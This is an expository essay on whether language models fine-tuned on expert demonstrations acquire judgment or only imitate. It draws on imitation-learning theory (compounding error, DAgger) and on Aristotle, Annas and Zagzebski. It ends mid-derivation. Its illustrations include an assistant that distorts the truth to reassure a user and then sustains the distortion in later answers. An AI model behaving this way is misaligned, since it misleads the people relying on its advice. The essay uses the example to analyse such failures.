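# Imitating expert outputs versus acquiring the competence that produced them

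## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires a skill from records of an expert at work. Engineers have long used it to steer cars and robots. It is now also a standard step in making chat assistants, where a developer collects exemplary responses and trains a language model to produce text like them. People have long asked whether apprentices who imitate an expert acquire the expert's judgment or only learn to produce work that looks similar. The same question applies to language models, where it can be stated mathematically and a growing number of experiments address it.

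This report uses one invented example throughout. A company fine-tunes an assistant on 1,000 answers by a respected counselor. The people who write to her all ask whether to disclose an awkward truth. One man knows that the house his sister is about to buy floods every spring. A woman has for years praised a portrait that her brother-in-law painted of her, but privately hates it. The counselor advises the man to tell his sister and the woman to keep her opinion to herself. Her replies vary in tone and length, but one rule accounts for all of them: she advises disclosure exactly when not knowing will harm someone.

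After training, the assistant receives the same 1,000 letters and reproduces her answers. What has it learned? Perhaps her rule. But suppose that in these letters harm nearly always came along with money or illness, as it well might. Then a rule of advising disclosure whenever a letter mentions money or illness gives the same answers, and so does a table of 1,000 stored replies. The difference appears only on a letter from outside the collection. A man wonders whether to tell a retired colleague that his own bonus was the larger one, twenty years ago. There is money in the letter and no harm, so the counselor would say to leave it, while the rule about money would have him confess. (Researchers call reliance on such a companion feature causal confusion.)

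Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar real case. The training data were expert traces in which a person searched the web, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On real questions, the fine-tuned model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that the model had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. Verma is arguing for reinforcement learning, and the anecdote does not rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too few examples or too small a model.

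Developers have a practical stake in the answer. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. Judgment can adapt to situations the rules don't cover, and Anthropic accepts some loss of predictability in return. It also suspects that training a model on a narrow behavior can affect its character more broadly. A model that has learned to recommend professional help whenever feelings come up, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. An assistant trained on the counselor's letters could therefore fall short of her judgment and also learn something she never meant to teach.

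### Policies, states and demonstrations

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The counselor has one, though she may never have put it into words, and training gives the assistant another. The *state* is all the information available to the policy when it acts. For a language model, the state is the text so far, here the correspondent's letter and any part of the reply already written. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A *demonstration* is a record of a situation and what the expert did in it, here one letter and the counselor's reply.

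The *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of steps in the task. A reply of 300 tokens has a horizon of 300 if each token counts as a step, or 1 if the whole reply is treated as a single action. This choice does not change the training formula below, but it matters for the analysis of errors, because one mistake can lead to another only when there is more than one step.

Training data are *on-policy* when the learner's own actions produced the situations in them. None of the 1,000 replies is on-policy, because the counselor wrote every half-finished reply in the data. When the assistant is in use, it has to continue its own half-finished replies. If it opens its answer about the portrait by urging the woman to confess tonight, the counselor's letters contain no example of how to continue, because she never wrote that in such a case. Song and Zheng (2026) state the general point in *A Survey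 of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that fixed demonstrations give no direct guidance for many of the histories a model's own output creates.

A situation is *off-distribution* if situations like it were rare or absent in the training data. The bad opening is one example. Another is a task in which the assistant comes upon the awkward truth while sorting someone's e-mail and has to decide what to do about it. A state can be on-policy without being off-distribution. If the assistant writes a sentence just as the counselor would have, the resulting state is on-policy and entirely familiar.

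### What the training formula asks for

Let $x$ be a letter and $c_1, \dots, c_T$ the tokens of the counselor's reply. Before token $t$ the state, $s_t$, consists of the letter and her first $t-1$ tokens. The model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability that it would write her whole reply is the product of the probabilities of her tokens, each given the letter and the part of her reply before it:

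$$\pi_\theta(c_1, \dots, c_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(c_t \mid s_t)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to raise this product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the thing to maximize into a loss to minimize. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the result, which in the present notation reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid s_t)$$

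If the model gave one of her tokens probability 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss for the collection is the sum of the losses for all 1,000 letters.

*Behavioral cloning* is the simplest kind of imitation learning: supervised training of a policy to predict the expert's action in the expert's own situations. *LM-GRASP* (2026), which trains a language model to put jobs in order by copying a search procedure, defines the loss as an average over recorded pairs of a state and the expert's action in it. For $N$ pairs this is

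$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the state in the $i$-th pair and $a_i$ the action. Let the states be the text so far and the actions the counselor's next tokens, and this is the SFT loss again, except that it takes an average where the other takes a sum. A thousand replies of 300 tokens each make 300,000 such pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) is more cautious and describes SFT as "closely related" to behavioral cloning, but at the level of tokens the two coincide.

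The same work writes the SFT loss as an expectation over letters $x$ from some distribution $\rho$ and over the replies that an expert policy $\pi^E$ would give to them. In that form one can see what perfect training would achieve, because the expected loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[H\big(\pi^E(\cdot\mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^E(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

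The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the counselor is, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between her policy and the model's, and it is zero only where they agree. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimizing policy matches hers on every kind of letter in $\rho$. Any behavior on letters outside $\rho$ is compatible with the minimum, so what the assistant does there depends on what else shaped it.

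Real training stops well short of this ideal, so a low loss is weak evidence of judgment. The loss weights every token equally. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens, only one of which carries the verdict, "tell" or "leave", and a well-trained model has a loss of one unit on each of the others. A model that always gets the verdict right has zero loss on that token. A model that guesses at random has an average loss of 0.69 there, about a quarter of one percent of the total. Guessing wrong doesn't raise the loss on later tokens either, because during training the model predicts them from text that contains the counselor's actual verdict, not its own. These figures are made up, and they do not prove that SFT fails to teach the verdict. Getting the verdict right still lowers the loss, so training still pushes the model that way. But imitating the counselor's manner well can account for nearly all of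 a good score. Song and Zheng cite Gudibande and colleagues' finding that a model can closely imitate a teacher's answer style and still have a gap in underlying competence.

### Where exemplary responses enter

Before it is trained on the counselor's letters, the assistant has already gone through *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Verma gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. The base model already has most of the knowledge, presumably including much of what people have written about secrets and the damage they do.

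The next stage, SFT, introduces exemplary responses. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model writes its own responses, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can check the outcome instead. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a common first stage of alignment, often with RLHF after it.

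Companies differ in how they train their models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude models: synthetic documents about the company's constitution, SFT on good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks. In one of the paper's experimental data sets, which is similar to the counselor's letters, a user asks for advice about an ethically ambiguous situation and the assistant gives a considered answer. A Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view, so an "expert" in this literature may be a person or another model.

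Because assistants are trained in several stages, it is harder to tell which stage produced a given behavior. When a finished assistant handles an awkward question well, it may have learned to do so from the demonstrations or from reinforcement learning, or the demonstrations may have brought out an ability it already had from pretraining. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies one stage and holds the others fixed.

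### What would count as competence

*Competence* here means the ability that produces good responses, and the evidence for it is behavior with four features. The most obvious is that the answers are right in new cases. The assistant should advise well on letters the counselor never saw, including letters about matters that never came up in her practice.

Another mark of competence is responding to the facts that matter. If the letter about the portrait had said that the brother-in-law, encouraged by years of praise, was about to give up his job and paint for a living, not knowing would harm someone, and the advice should be reversed. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that moral tests for language models tend to highlight the relevant features in advance. In real letters the decisive fact may be mentioned only in passing or left out, so a competent adviser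 would sometimes reply with a question. The paper's own method therefore scores whether a model identifies and weighs the relevant features, and whether it recognizes that it needs to know more.

Competence also requires ignoring what does not matter. A letter that is reworded or signed with another name should get the same advice. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests a version of this by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after morally irrelevant changes. This method avoids the circularity of having a language model grade another's moral competence, since the grader would need that same competence.

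In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) combine sensitivity and indifference in their definition of a coherent policy, which keeps its verdict while the morally relevant features stay the same and can change it when they change. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three scripted dilemmas, each in five paraphrases and at five levels of stakes, with 100 runs per combination. In one dilemma, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet recommended it in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension, which is a desirable response to the stakes. Yet paraphrasing alone changed the rate of a verdict from this model by as much as 99 percentage points within a single level of stakes. None of the nine models was coherent across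 all three dilemmas. Three forced-choice dilemmas are a small sample, but reversing the advice in response to a paraphrase is a failure under any moral theory.

Another of their dilemmas concerns disclosure. A financial company's agent could tell a prospective customer a detail of the data policy or only link to the policy page, which was the preferred option under its instructions. Claude Sonnet disclosed the detail almost every time, Kimi K2.6 withheld it in 85 to 90% of runs, and both scored about 0.8 out of 1. By design, the score does not depend on which choice is right. An agent can therefore be steady and sensitive and still give bad advice, so right answers have to stay on the list.

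The last mark of competence is recovering from one's own errors. If a competent assistant had urged the woman with the portrait to confess tonight, it would notice in the next sentence that nobody stands to be hurt, and take the advice back. Song and Zheng describe a parallel in mathematics, where the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue once a student has made a wrong step. The counselor's letters are poor material for learning to recover, because she removed any false starts before sending them.

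All four marks are behavioral, so one can check them without settling whether a language model has motives. Some philosophers will think that this leaves out the main thing, and Aristotle already asked for more than right acts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a modest sense of moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and reach fitting judgments, from a strong sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. In the strong sense, current models have no moral competence, however well they advise. The dispute among people who train models is about the modest sense, which is demanding enough that it remains an open question whether the counselor's assistant meets it.

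### The views in dispute

Aristotle and his successors hold that copying right acts is only the start of virtue, because the learner must learn to see what makes them right and choose them for that reason. Critics of behavioral cloning argue that it fails in known ways, as when small errors lead the learner into situations the expert never showed, or when the policy relies on the wrong cue. Some of them conclude that the expert has to correct what the learner itself does, as in DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Defenders of demonstrations reply that good ones are enough, at least for a capable pretrained model. Kutasov and colleagues found demonstrations of desired behavior often insufficient, and they hold that demonstrations must include the reasons for the behavior.

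## What an apprentice in virtue must learn beyond the model's acts

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people acquire virtues such as justice and courage much as they learn a trade, by practicing it before they are good at it. Builders learn by building, lyre players learn by playing the lyre, and we become just by doing just acts. In the fourth chapter of Book II, he raises a difficulty for this view. Someone who writes grammatical sentences is presumably already a grammarian, and someone who plays music is already a musician. By the same reasoning, anyone who does just acts is already just, so nobody could become just by doing them.

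He replies that the reasoning fails even for grammar. A person can write something grammatical by chance or at someone else's suggestion. A schoolboy who copies a correct Latin sentence from the board may know no Latin. He becomes a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. This breaks the circle, since a beginner can produce the right sentence, or do the just act, at another's prompting before he has the ability behind it.

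Aristotle adds that the gap is wider for virtue than for the arts. The product of an art has its goodness in itself, so a sound wall is sound whoever built it and for whatever reason. A just act is one a just person would do, but the person who does it is just only if he does it as just people do. To do that, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

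The man whose sister is about to buy the house that floods might tell her so in the same words in any of three cases. He may let it slip while complaining about the state of the road, with no idea that it matters to her. He may tell her because he hopes to buy the house himself. Or he may tell her out of honesty this week, but keep quiet next month when the awkward truth is about his own house.

A single act shows none of the three conditions, and a long record shows some of them better than others. A man who keeps getting it right in varied cases, with no one there to prompt him, very likely knows what he is doing, because luck seldom repeats itself. Firmness of character shows over years and under pressure, though a slightly stronger temptation than any he has faced might still break him. The motive is the hardest to establish. If he loses money by telling his sister, greed was not his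 reason, but he may have wanted her gratitude or a good opinion of himself. Each new case can rule out one ulterior motive and leave others possible. Aristotle suggests looking at pleasure and pain, since a man who stands his ground gladly, or at least without distress, is brave, and one who hates doing it is not. This test helps, but it is limited because people can pretend to be glad.

According to Aristotle, the arts require only one of the three conditions, knowledge, but for virtue knowledge has little weight and the other two count for everything. The four marks of competence are marks of conduct, so they are mainly evidence of knowledge, the condition he cares about least, and, with a long enough record, of firmness. He must still think a virtuous person needs understanding, because elsewhere in the work he makes practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in varied circumstances,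 a requirement for virtue. When he gives knowledge little weight, he is presumably thinking of people who can say what justice is but don't practice it.

### Skill and routine

Repetition alone does not turn acts into character. Aristotle observes that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, which is why players need teachers. He also doubts that a teacher could just hand over a set of precepts. Conduct, like health, has no fixed rules, so the agent has to consider what suits the occasion, as a doctor or a navigator does. For the same reason, a learner can go wrong by copying a good model exactly. A trainer who knows that ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little should not automatically prescribe six, which would be too little for Milo, the champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. A beginner who copied Milo's diet would eat too much because he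 had not learned the judgment that fitted the diet to Milo.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas bases her account of virtue on a comparison with skill. In passages that DRMacIver (2021) quotes in *Revisiting Intelligent Virtue*, she contrasts practical skill with routine. A routine, such as the usual trip to work, is reliable because the response is the same every time. A good pianist also acts from habit, without reasoning out each movement, but her habits let her respond to what a particular piece or hall requires. A routine doesn't prepare a person for a sudden alarm, and Annas cites Aristotle's remark that staying calm in one is a better sign of courage than staying calm in a foreseen danger, because it depends less on preparation.

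Annas holds that virtue resembles the skills that involve both what she calls the need to learn and the drive to aspire. The need to learn is clear, since nobody works out from scratch how to build. But even at this stage the learner has to find out which parts of the teacher's conduct to follow. Suppose the counselor takes on a human apprentice. He sees that she answers letters the day they arrive, opens with a word of thanks, writes long sentences, and advises disclosure when ignorance would do harm. He can see all of this equally well, but only some of it makes her advice good. According to Stonestreet's review of *Intelligent Virtue*, Annas's answer is that the learner must come to understand the teacher's reasons, and will only then decide correctly in new contexts.

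The drive to aspire takes the learner past imitation. She wants to understand what she is doing, do it for herself, and get better at it as she meets new challenges. In a later paper, *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, Annas (2016) writes that such a learner, in a new situation, will probably do something of a different type from anything she saw her teacher do, yet still exercise the same virtue. Annas adds that she also becomes able to ask whether what she learned as a virtue aims at the good or is mere convention. Exact copying rules this out. If the apprentice's only standard is what the counselor would have written, he will reproduce her mistakes and count them as successes.

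Annas's account assumes that behind the varied acts there is a single trait, such as honesty or bravery, for the learner to grasp. She imagines a young person who has thought of bravery in terms of warriors and then sees a friend with cancer being brave in the hospital. Robert Merrihew Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, doubts that the two kinds of bravery are a single ability. The soldier accepts a danger he could run from, while the patient has to deal well with one she cannot escape. Adams also cites a very large study of children in grades 5 to 8, which found very little correlation in honesty across types of situation. His explanation is that lying, stealing and cheating on a test are bad for different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and motives to resist each.

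If Adams is right, an apprentice who has shown good judgment about awkward truths may still have none about borrowed money. This is a serious objection to the idea that virtue is a single skill, but it doesn't show that copying is enough. Although Adams and Annas disagree about what a learner must understand, both think she must understand something. Adams recalls that his own parents said little about particular virtues but gave reasons constantly and let their children question them.

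### Learning that an act is noble before learning why

Annas makes giving and receiving reasons central to learning. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, finds a slower process in Aristotle. His *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980) begins from Aristotle's warning that only people with a good upbringing will profit from lectures on ethics. Such people already have what Aristotle calls "the that", the knowledge that certain acts are noble or just. The lectures can then supply "the because", an understanding of why they are.

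On this reading, the learner first learns that particular acts were noble in particular circumstances, because Aristotle did not think that rules or traditional precepts could neatly capture what is noble. From many such cases she acquires a general way of valuing things that she could not reduce to a precept. Practice gives her these examples, and it also lets her discover for herself that what she was told is true. At first a girl shares her belongings because her father tells her to and says that it is just. By sharing them she discovers that he was right, and she can then say she has learned it in a sense that a child who has only heard it cannot.

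Burnyeat uses pleasure to explain how practice could yield knowledge. A virtuous person chooses just acts for their own sake, that is, because they are just, so enjoying them properly means enjoying them as just. Someone who has come to enjoy an act in this way has come to value its justice, which she had only heard about before. Learning to enjoy just acts properly is therefore the same process as learning that they are worth doing for themselves, and it takes time. The girl does not yet have the virtue because she cannot say why sharing is just. She will need that understanding to correct and complete her perception of particular cases.

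The argument depends heavily on the word "proper". A child who shares may come to enjoy the praise, and to an onlooker she seems just as pleased as a child who enjoys the sharing. Burnyeat explains well what a successful upbringing gives a learner, but he says less about what makes it succeed. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, disputes how much the learner gains. He opposes "intellectualist" readings, on which habituation already engages reason and teaches her to identify noble acts. If Harley is right, someone with excellent habits may have much less insight than Burnyeat supposes.

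Botian Liu (2026) comes closer to Burnyeat in a dissertation that builds on Annas. Liu argues that a learner must change significantly through cultivating virtue before she can grasp what virtue is, because being virtuous involves experiences that theoretical study does not provide. That would limit what anyone could learn from watching a model, however closely.

### The case for following people one admires

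Annas and Burnyeat treat the model as a starting point, but Linda Zagzebski gives models a far larger role. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) defines every basic moral concept by reference to exemplars, people of outstanding goodness whom we pick out through admiration rather than by checking them against a description. She takes the method from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's work on how words refer. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical formula, and they meant liquid like *that*, whatever it turned out to consist of. Similarly, as Zagzebski puts it in *Virtue Theory and Exemplars*, a good person is a person like *that*, and we discover the virtues by investigating such people, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

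This theory has clear attractions as an account of learning. It explains how a beginner can get started, since a child can point to an admirable aunt long before she can define a virtue or follow an argument about one. It also explains why she would want to. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) recommends the theory for moral education because admiration is an emotion that motivates people to become like those they admire. Adams complains that Annas says too little about how anyone comes to want to be brave or just, and Zagzebski at least has an answer. Her method also leaves room for discovery, because studying exemplars may reveal that their goodness lies in something nobody had expected.

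According to exemplarism, becoming like an exemplar takes more than copying their acts. Putnam imagined a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different composition, and argued that it would not be water. By the same reasoning, someone who did everything an exemplar does but lacked whatever makes the exemplar good would not be the same kind of person.

The main worry is that people admire the wrong things. A review essay on Zagzebski's later book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2019), raises this worry and also questions whether the theory can guide moral development in practice. According to a review of her Gifford Lectures, Zagzebski accepts that emotions, including admiration, can fail to fit their objects, as when someone gets angry at a person for being kind, but she thinks that on reflection we should trust them as reliable guides to how things are.

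But if reflection draws on moral views the learner already holds, admiration is not the foundation. If it draws only on more admiration, a community that admires cruel men may never find out its mistake. In *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, Stueber (2023) has his own worries about exemplarism and prefers Adam Smith's theory, in which we judge conduct from the standpoint of an impartial spectator. This difficulty about reflection seems to me to damage exemplarism more as a foundation for ethics than as a description of how people learn. Children can begin with flawed models and correct them later, as countries do when they debunk their heroes.

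### Acts, motives and ways of seeing

Philosophers who agree that learners should emulate good people still disagree about what emulation is. Possible answers include copying a model's acts, adopting her motives, and learning to see situations as she does. *Rethinking emulation* describes this debate as unsettled and argues that Zagzebski's account falls short as a theory of moral development.

A model's acts are the easiest thing to copy because anyone can observe them. *The Phronimos as a moral exemplar* reports Rosalind Hursthouse's advice that the student of virtue look to the practically wise person and do what that person does. A beginner may have no better guide, but the advice works badly when the learner's situation or abilities differ from the model's, as they nearly always do when the model is a hero. A much-discussed example, from an article by J. O. Urmson, is the soldier who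 throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Few of his admirers will ever be in his position, but they can infer from his act how much other people's lives mattered to him, and let that affect how they treat their colleagues. Simone Grigoletto (2018) distinguishes something like this inference from strict emulation, and argues that problems arise when ordinary people take heroes and saints as exemplars to emulate.

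A motive carries over to new situations better than an act does. Adams's parents talked mostly about right and wrong action, but they also taught that the worth of a right act depends largely on a good motive, above all love of others. Still, a good motive does not settle what to do. The man who loves his sister may keep quiet because he sees how happy she is about the house. He also has to notice that her happiness will last only until the spring. Burnyeat attributes to Aristotle the view that the virtues need this kind of "educated perception", which goes beyond applying general rules.

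Perception is not enough either. As Annas points out, a cruel person may read other people's feelings as sensitively as a tactful one and use the knowledge to hurt them. An apprentice needs both the counselor's concern for her correspondents and her ability to see what will harm them. He can observe neither directly, so he has to infer them from what she writes, what she asks about first, and what she passes over.

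A beginner will find it hard to detect the judgment behind a role model's acts because he lacks that judgment himself. Henderson (2023), in *Entangled phronesis and the four causes of emulation*, proposes that immature learners acquire virtue by sharing in a role model's practical wisdom, to a degree that depends on their own development of character. This fits ordinary experience fairly well. A boy who asks his mother whether he should own up is using her judgment while he forms his own. The wider literature has moved in a similar direction. *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue* reports that early virtue ethicists treated the virtuous person as a model for direct imitation, but that more recent work, following a number of objections, concentrates on understanding the qualities that make such a person virtuous.

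### Where the comparison with skill breaks down

Aristotle's contrast between virtue and the arts is the obvious test for Annas. A builder who puts up sound walls only for the money can still be a good builder, but a man who tells the truth only for money is not honest. If skill leaves motive out, virtue cannot be just another skill. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, replies that the difference arises because we judge the performance when we assess skill and the performer when we assess virtue. He argues that it disappears once we judge the performer in both cases. A builder who cuts corners whenever the inspector is away may have built one excellent wall, but we would still hesitate to call him a good builder.

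That point is fair about builders but less convincing about grammarians, since someone can be an excellent grammarian and detest grammar, while on Aristotle's view nobody who detests temperance is temperate. The comparison between virtue and skill seems more useful for explaining what a virtuous person understands than what she wants. Annas first defended it on roughly those terms in *Virtue as a skill*, arguing that ancient philosophers were interested in skill for its intellectual structure, meaning a grasp of the field's principles and an ability to reflect on what justifies particular actions.

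Another objection to this emphasis on justification is that many decent people cannot explain what they do. Annas distinguishes virtue, which teachers convey by giving reasons, from a knack, which a learner merely picks up. Stonestreet remarks that Annas's demand for articulate reasons sets the bar rather high. DRMacIver imagines someone who always does the right thing unthinkingly, out of natural pleasantness, and concludes that on Annas's account this person would be ethical but not virtuous. That is an odd result if virtue is supposed to be what we admire in good people.

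In her lecture *Virtue and Heroism* (2016), Annas herself quotes people who might seem to be of this kind: rescuers of Jews during the Holocaust. One said that anyone would have done the same, and another called it "common sense and common caring for people". Annas finds it unsatisfactory to admire such people as models while dismissing their own account of what they did. Their answers are short, but "caring for people" is a reason, and arguably the right one.

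Her view can accommodate them if it asks only that a person act for reasons she could give in some form afterwards. Stonestreet reads her this way and compares a tennis player who returns the ball without deliberating and can later say why she hit it where she did. A harder case is someone who acts well in one unfamiliar situation after another but can say nothing about why. It seems better to credit that person with an understanding she cannot put into words than with a knack, because we would not expect a knack to carry over to new situations. Being unable to explain one's actions is therefore weak evidence against virtue, though it makes a person a poor teacher.

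Explaining virtue fluently is also weak evidence of having it. Aristotle complains of people who take refuge in theory and expect philosophy to make them good. He compares them to patients who listen carefully to their doctors but do nothing they are told.

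## Why small errors in cloned behavior can grow

When engineers taught cars to steer by example, they encountered a gap between copying a driver's correct actions and driving unaided. In work published in 1989, Dean Pomerleau drove a vehicle called NavLab while a computer recorded camera images and steering angles, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simpler version that uses a video game. A person drives around the course, and a linear predictor learns to map each screen image to the person's steering. The predictor does about as well on held-out recordings as on its training recordings. But when it steers the car itself, it fails three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixes this.

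Bagnell explains the crashes by the way errors cascade, since neither a weak model nor a shortage of data accounts for them. When a driving program steers slightly wrong, the car moves away from the middle of the road, and the next image looks unlike most of the images in the program's training. The program is then more likely to steer wrong again, which takes the car closer to the edge, where the human driver almost never went. This difference between the situations in training and those the policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and here the policy's own actions cause it. The resulting growth in total error is called compounding error. A program that classifies photographs doesn't have this problem, because mistaking one cat for a dog doesn't make it more likely to misjudge the next photograph.

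### Deriving the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the cloned policy's extra cost that grows with the square of the horizon $T$. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the cloned one is $\hat\pi$. At step $t$ of the expert's own run, the clone would choose a different action with probability $\varepsilon_t$. The average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps is $\varepsilon$, which is the error rate measured on held-out demonstrations.

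Now let the expert and the clone start from the same situation and have the same luck. Their runs are identical until the clone first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From that point on the clone may be in situations that the demonstrations never covered, so the training error puts no limit on what it does there. The proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and at each of the $T-t$ steps that remain. Adding up the possibilities gives

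$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can disrupt.

Many tasks stay far below the bound. A clone reaches it only if its slips come early, go uncorrected, and incur the maximum cost at every later step. If the clone is equally likely to slip at every step, the sum in the middle comes to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an example in which the clone's total cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. This can describe a driver who, with probability $\varepsilon T$, takes the wrong turning at the first junction and incurs the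 full cost of 1 at every step for the rest of the trip, and who otherwise drives like the expert.

They also cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to writing. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. Imagine an adviser who takes the same side in each sentence as in the last, except that 1% of the time he switches by mistake. After one switch, he argues for the wrong side until a second mistake switches him back. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 2 wrong sentences in 20 and about 29 in 100. Every sentence is equally hard for the adviser, and he is wrong this often only because he assumes his last sentence was right.

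### What an error rate of one percent comes to

Suppose a policy slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and that after a slip every later step is wrong too. By step $t$ it has slipped at least once with probability $1-0.99^t$, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.99^{\,t}\right)$$

If the policy instead repairs each slip before the next step, the expected number is simply $0.01\,T$.

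| Steps | Wrong steps if slips are repaired at once | Wrong steps if slips are never repaired | The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Increasing the task from 20 steps to 100 makes it five times as long but produces about nineteen times as many unrepaired mistakes. By 1,000 steps the bound is no longer informative, because it allows 10,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 63% in both middle columns, so the difference between 1 mistake and 37 comes entirely from what happens after a slip.

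Most real tasks fall somewhere between the two columns. Ross and colleagues describe the middle ground with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. This is the formal version of recoverability. They prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, so if no slip costs more than the equivalent of three wrong steps, the expected damage over 100 steps is at most 3. There is a catch, though. In this theorem $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, while cloning controls only the error rate in the expert's situations. A car that the expert could easily steer back to the middle of the road will still crash if the clone at the wheel has never seen anyone do it. (DAgger has a linear guarantee because it trains the learner in its own situations.)

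Something similar can happen in a long conversation. Early on, the man whose sister is about to buy the house asks the assistant whether the flooding is serious. Wanting to reassure him, the assistant writes that a little water in spring seldom does much harm. He then asks whether his sister needs a survey, whether she should pay for insurance, and what to say if she mentions the smell in the cellar. An honest answer to any of these questions would contradict the first answer, so the assistant can either retract it or play down the smell as well.

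Suppose a model trained to imitate experts has a 1% chance of slightly distorting the truth in each answer, until it first does so. If it then keeps every later answer consistent with the distorted one, a conversation of 20 answers contains about 2 distorted answers on average. About 82% of these conversations contain none, while the other 18% contain about 11 each on average. If the model instead corrects a distorted answer in its next turn, the overall average falls to about 0.2. A developer who checked only the first answer in each conversation would find 1% distorted in both cases.

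Bagnell limits the argument by noting that the horizon that matters is the number of decisions one mistake can affect, which may be much smaller than the total number of decisions. If an assistant answers 100 letters from 100 strangers, a bad reply to one has no effect on the next. Within a single letter, a bad opening can still spoil the rest, and an early mistake can do the same in a long conversation or a task where the assistant works alone for hours.

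### Why longer demonstrations can help

The quadratic bound describes how the performance gap between learner and expert can grow with the horizon $T$ at a given error rate $\varepsilon$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how well a learner can do with a fixed number of demonstrations. They analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, and assumed that the learner uses one policy at every step and that the expert's policy is among those the learner could end up with (realizability). Under these assumptions, the gap grows only linearly with the horizon. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that in some situations a longer horizon then does no harm.

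A simplified case shows where the second factor of $T$ goes. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and training chooses among $M$ policies of this fixed kind, one of which is the expert's. For any candidate, let $\delta$ be the chance that it would depart from the expert at least once in the course of a whole demonstration. It agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\delta}$. A candidate that contradicts even one recorded action gave that action probability zero, so its logarithmic loss is infinite, while the expert's own policy has a loss of zero. Training therefore picks a candidate that agrees with everything in the record. With a probability of at least 95%, every candidate that does so satisfies

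$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\ln(20M)}{n}$$

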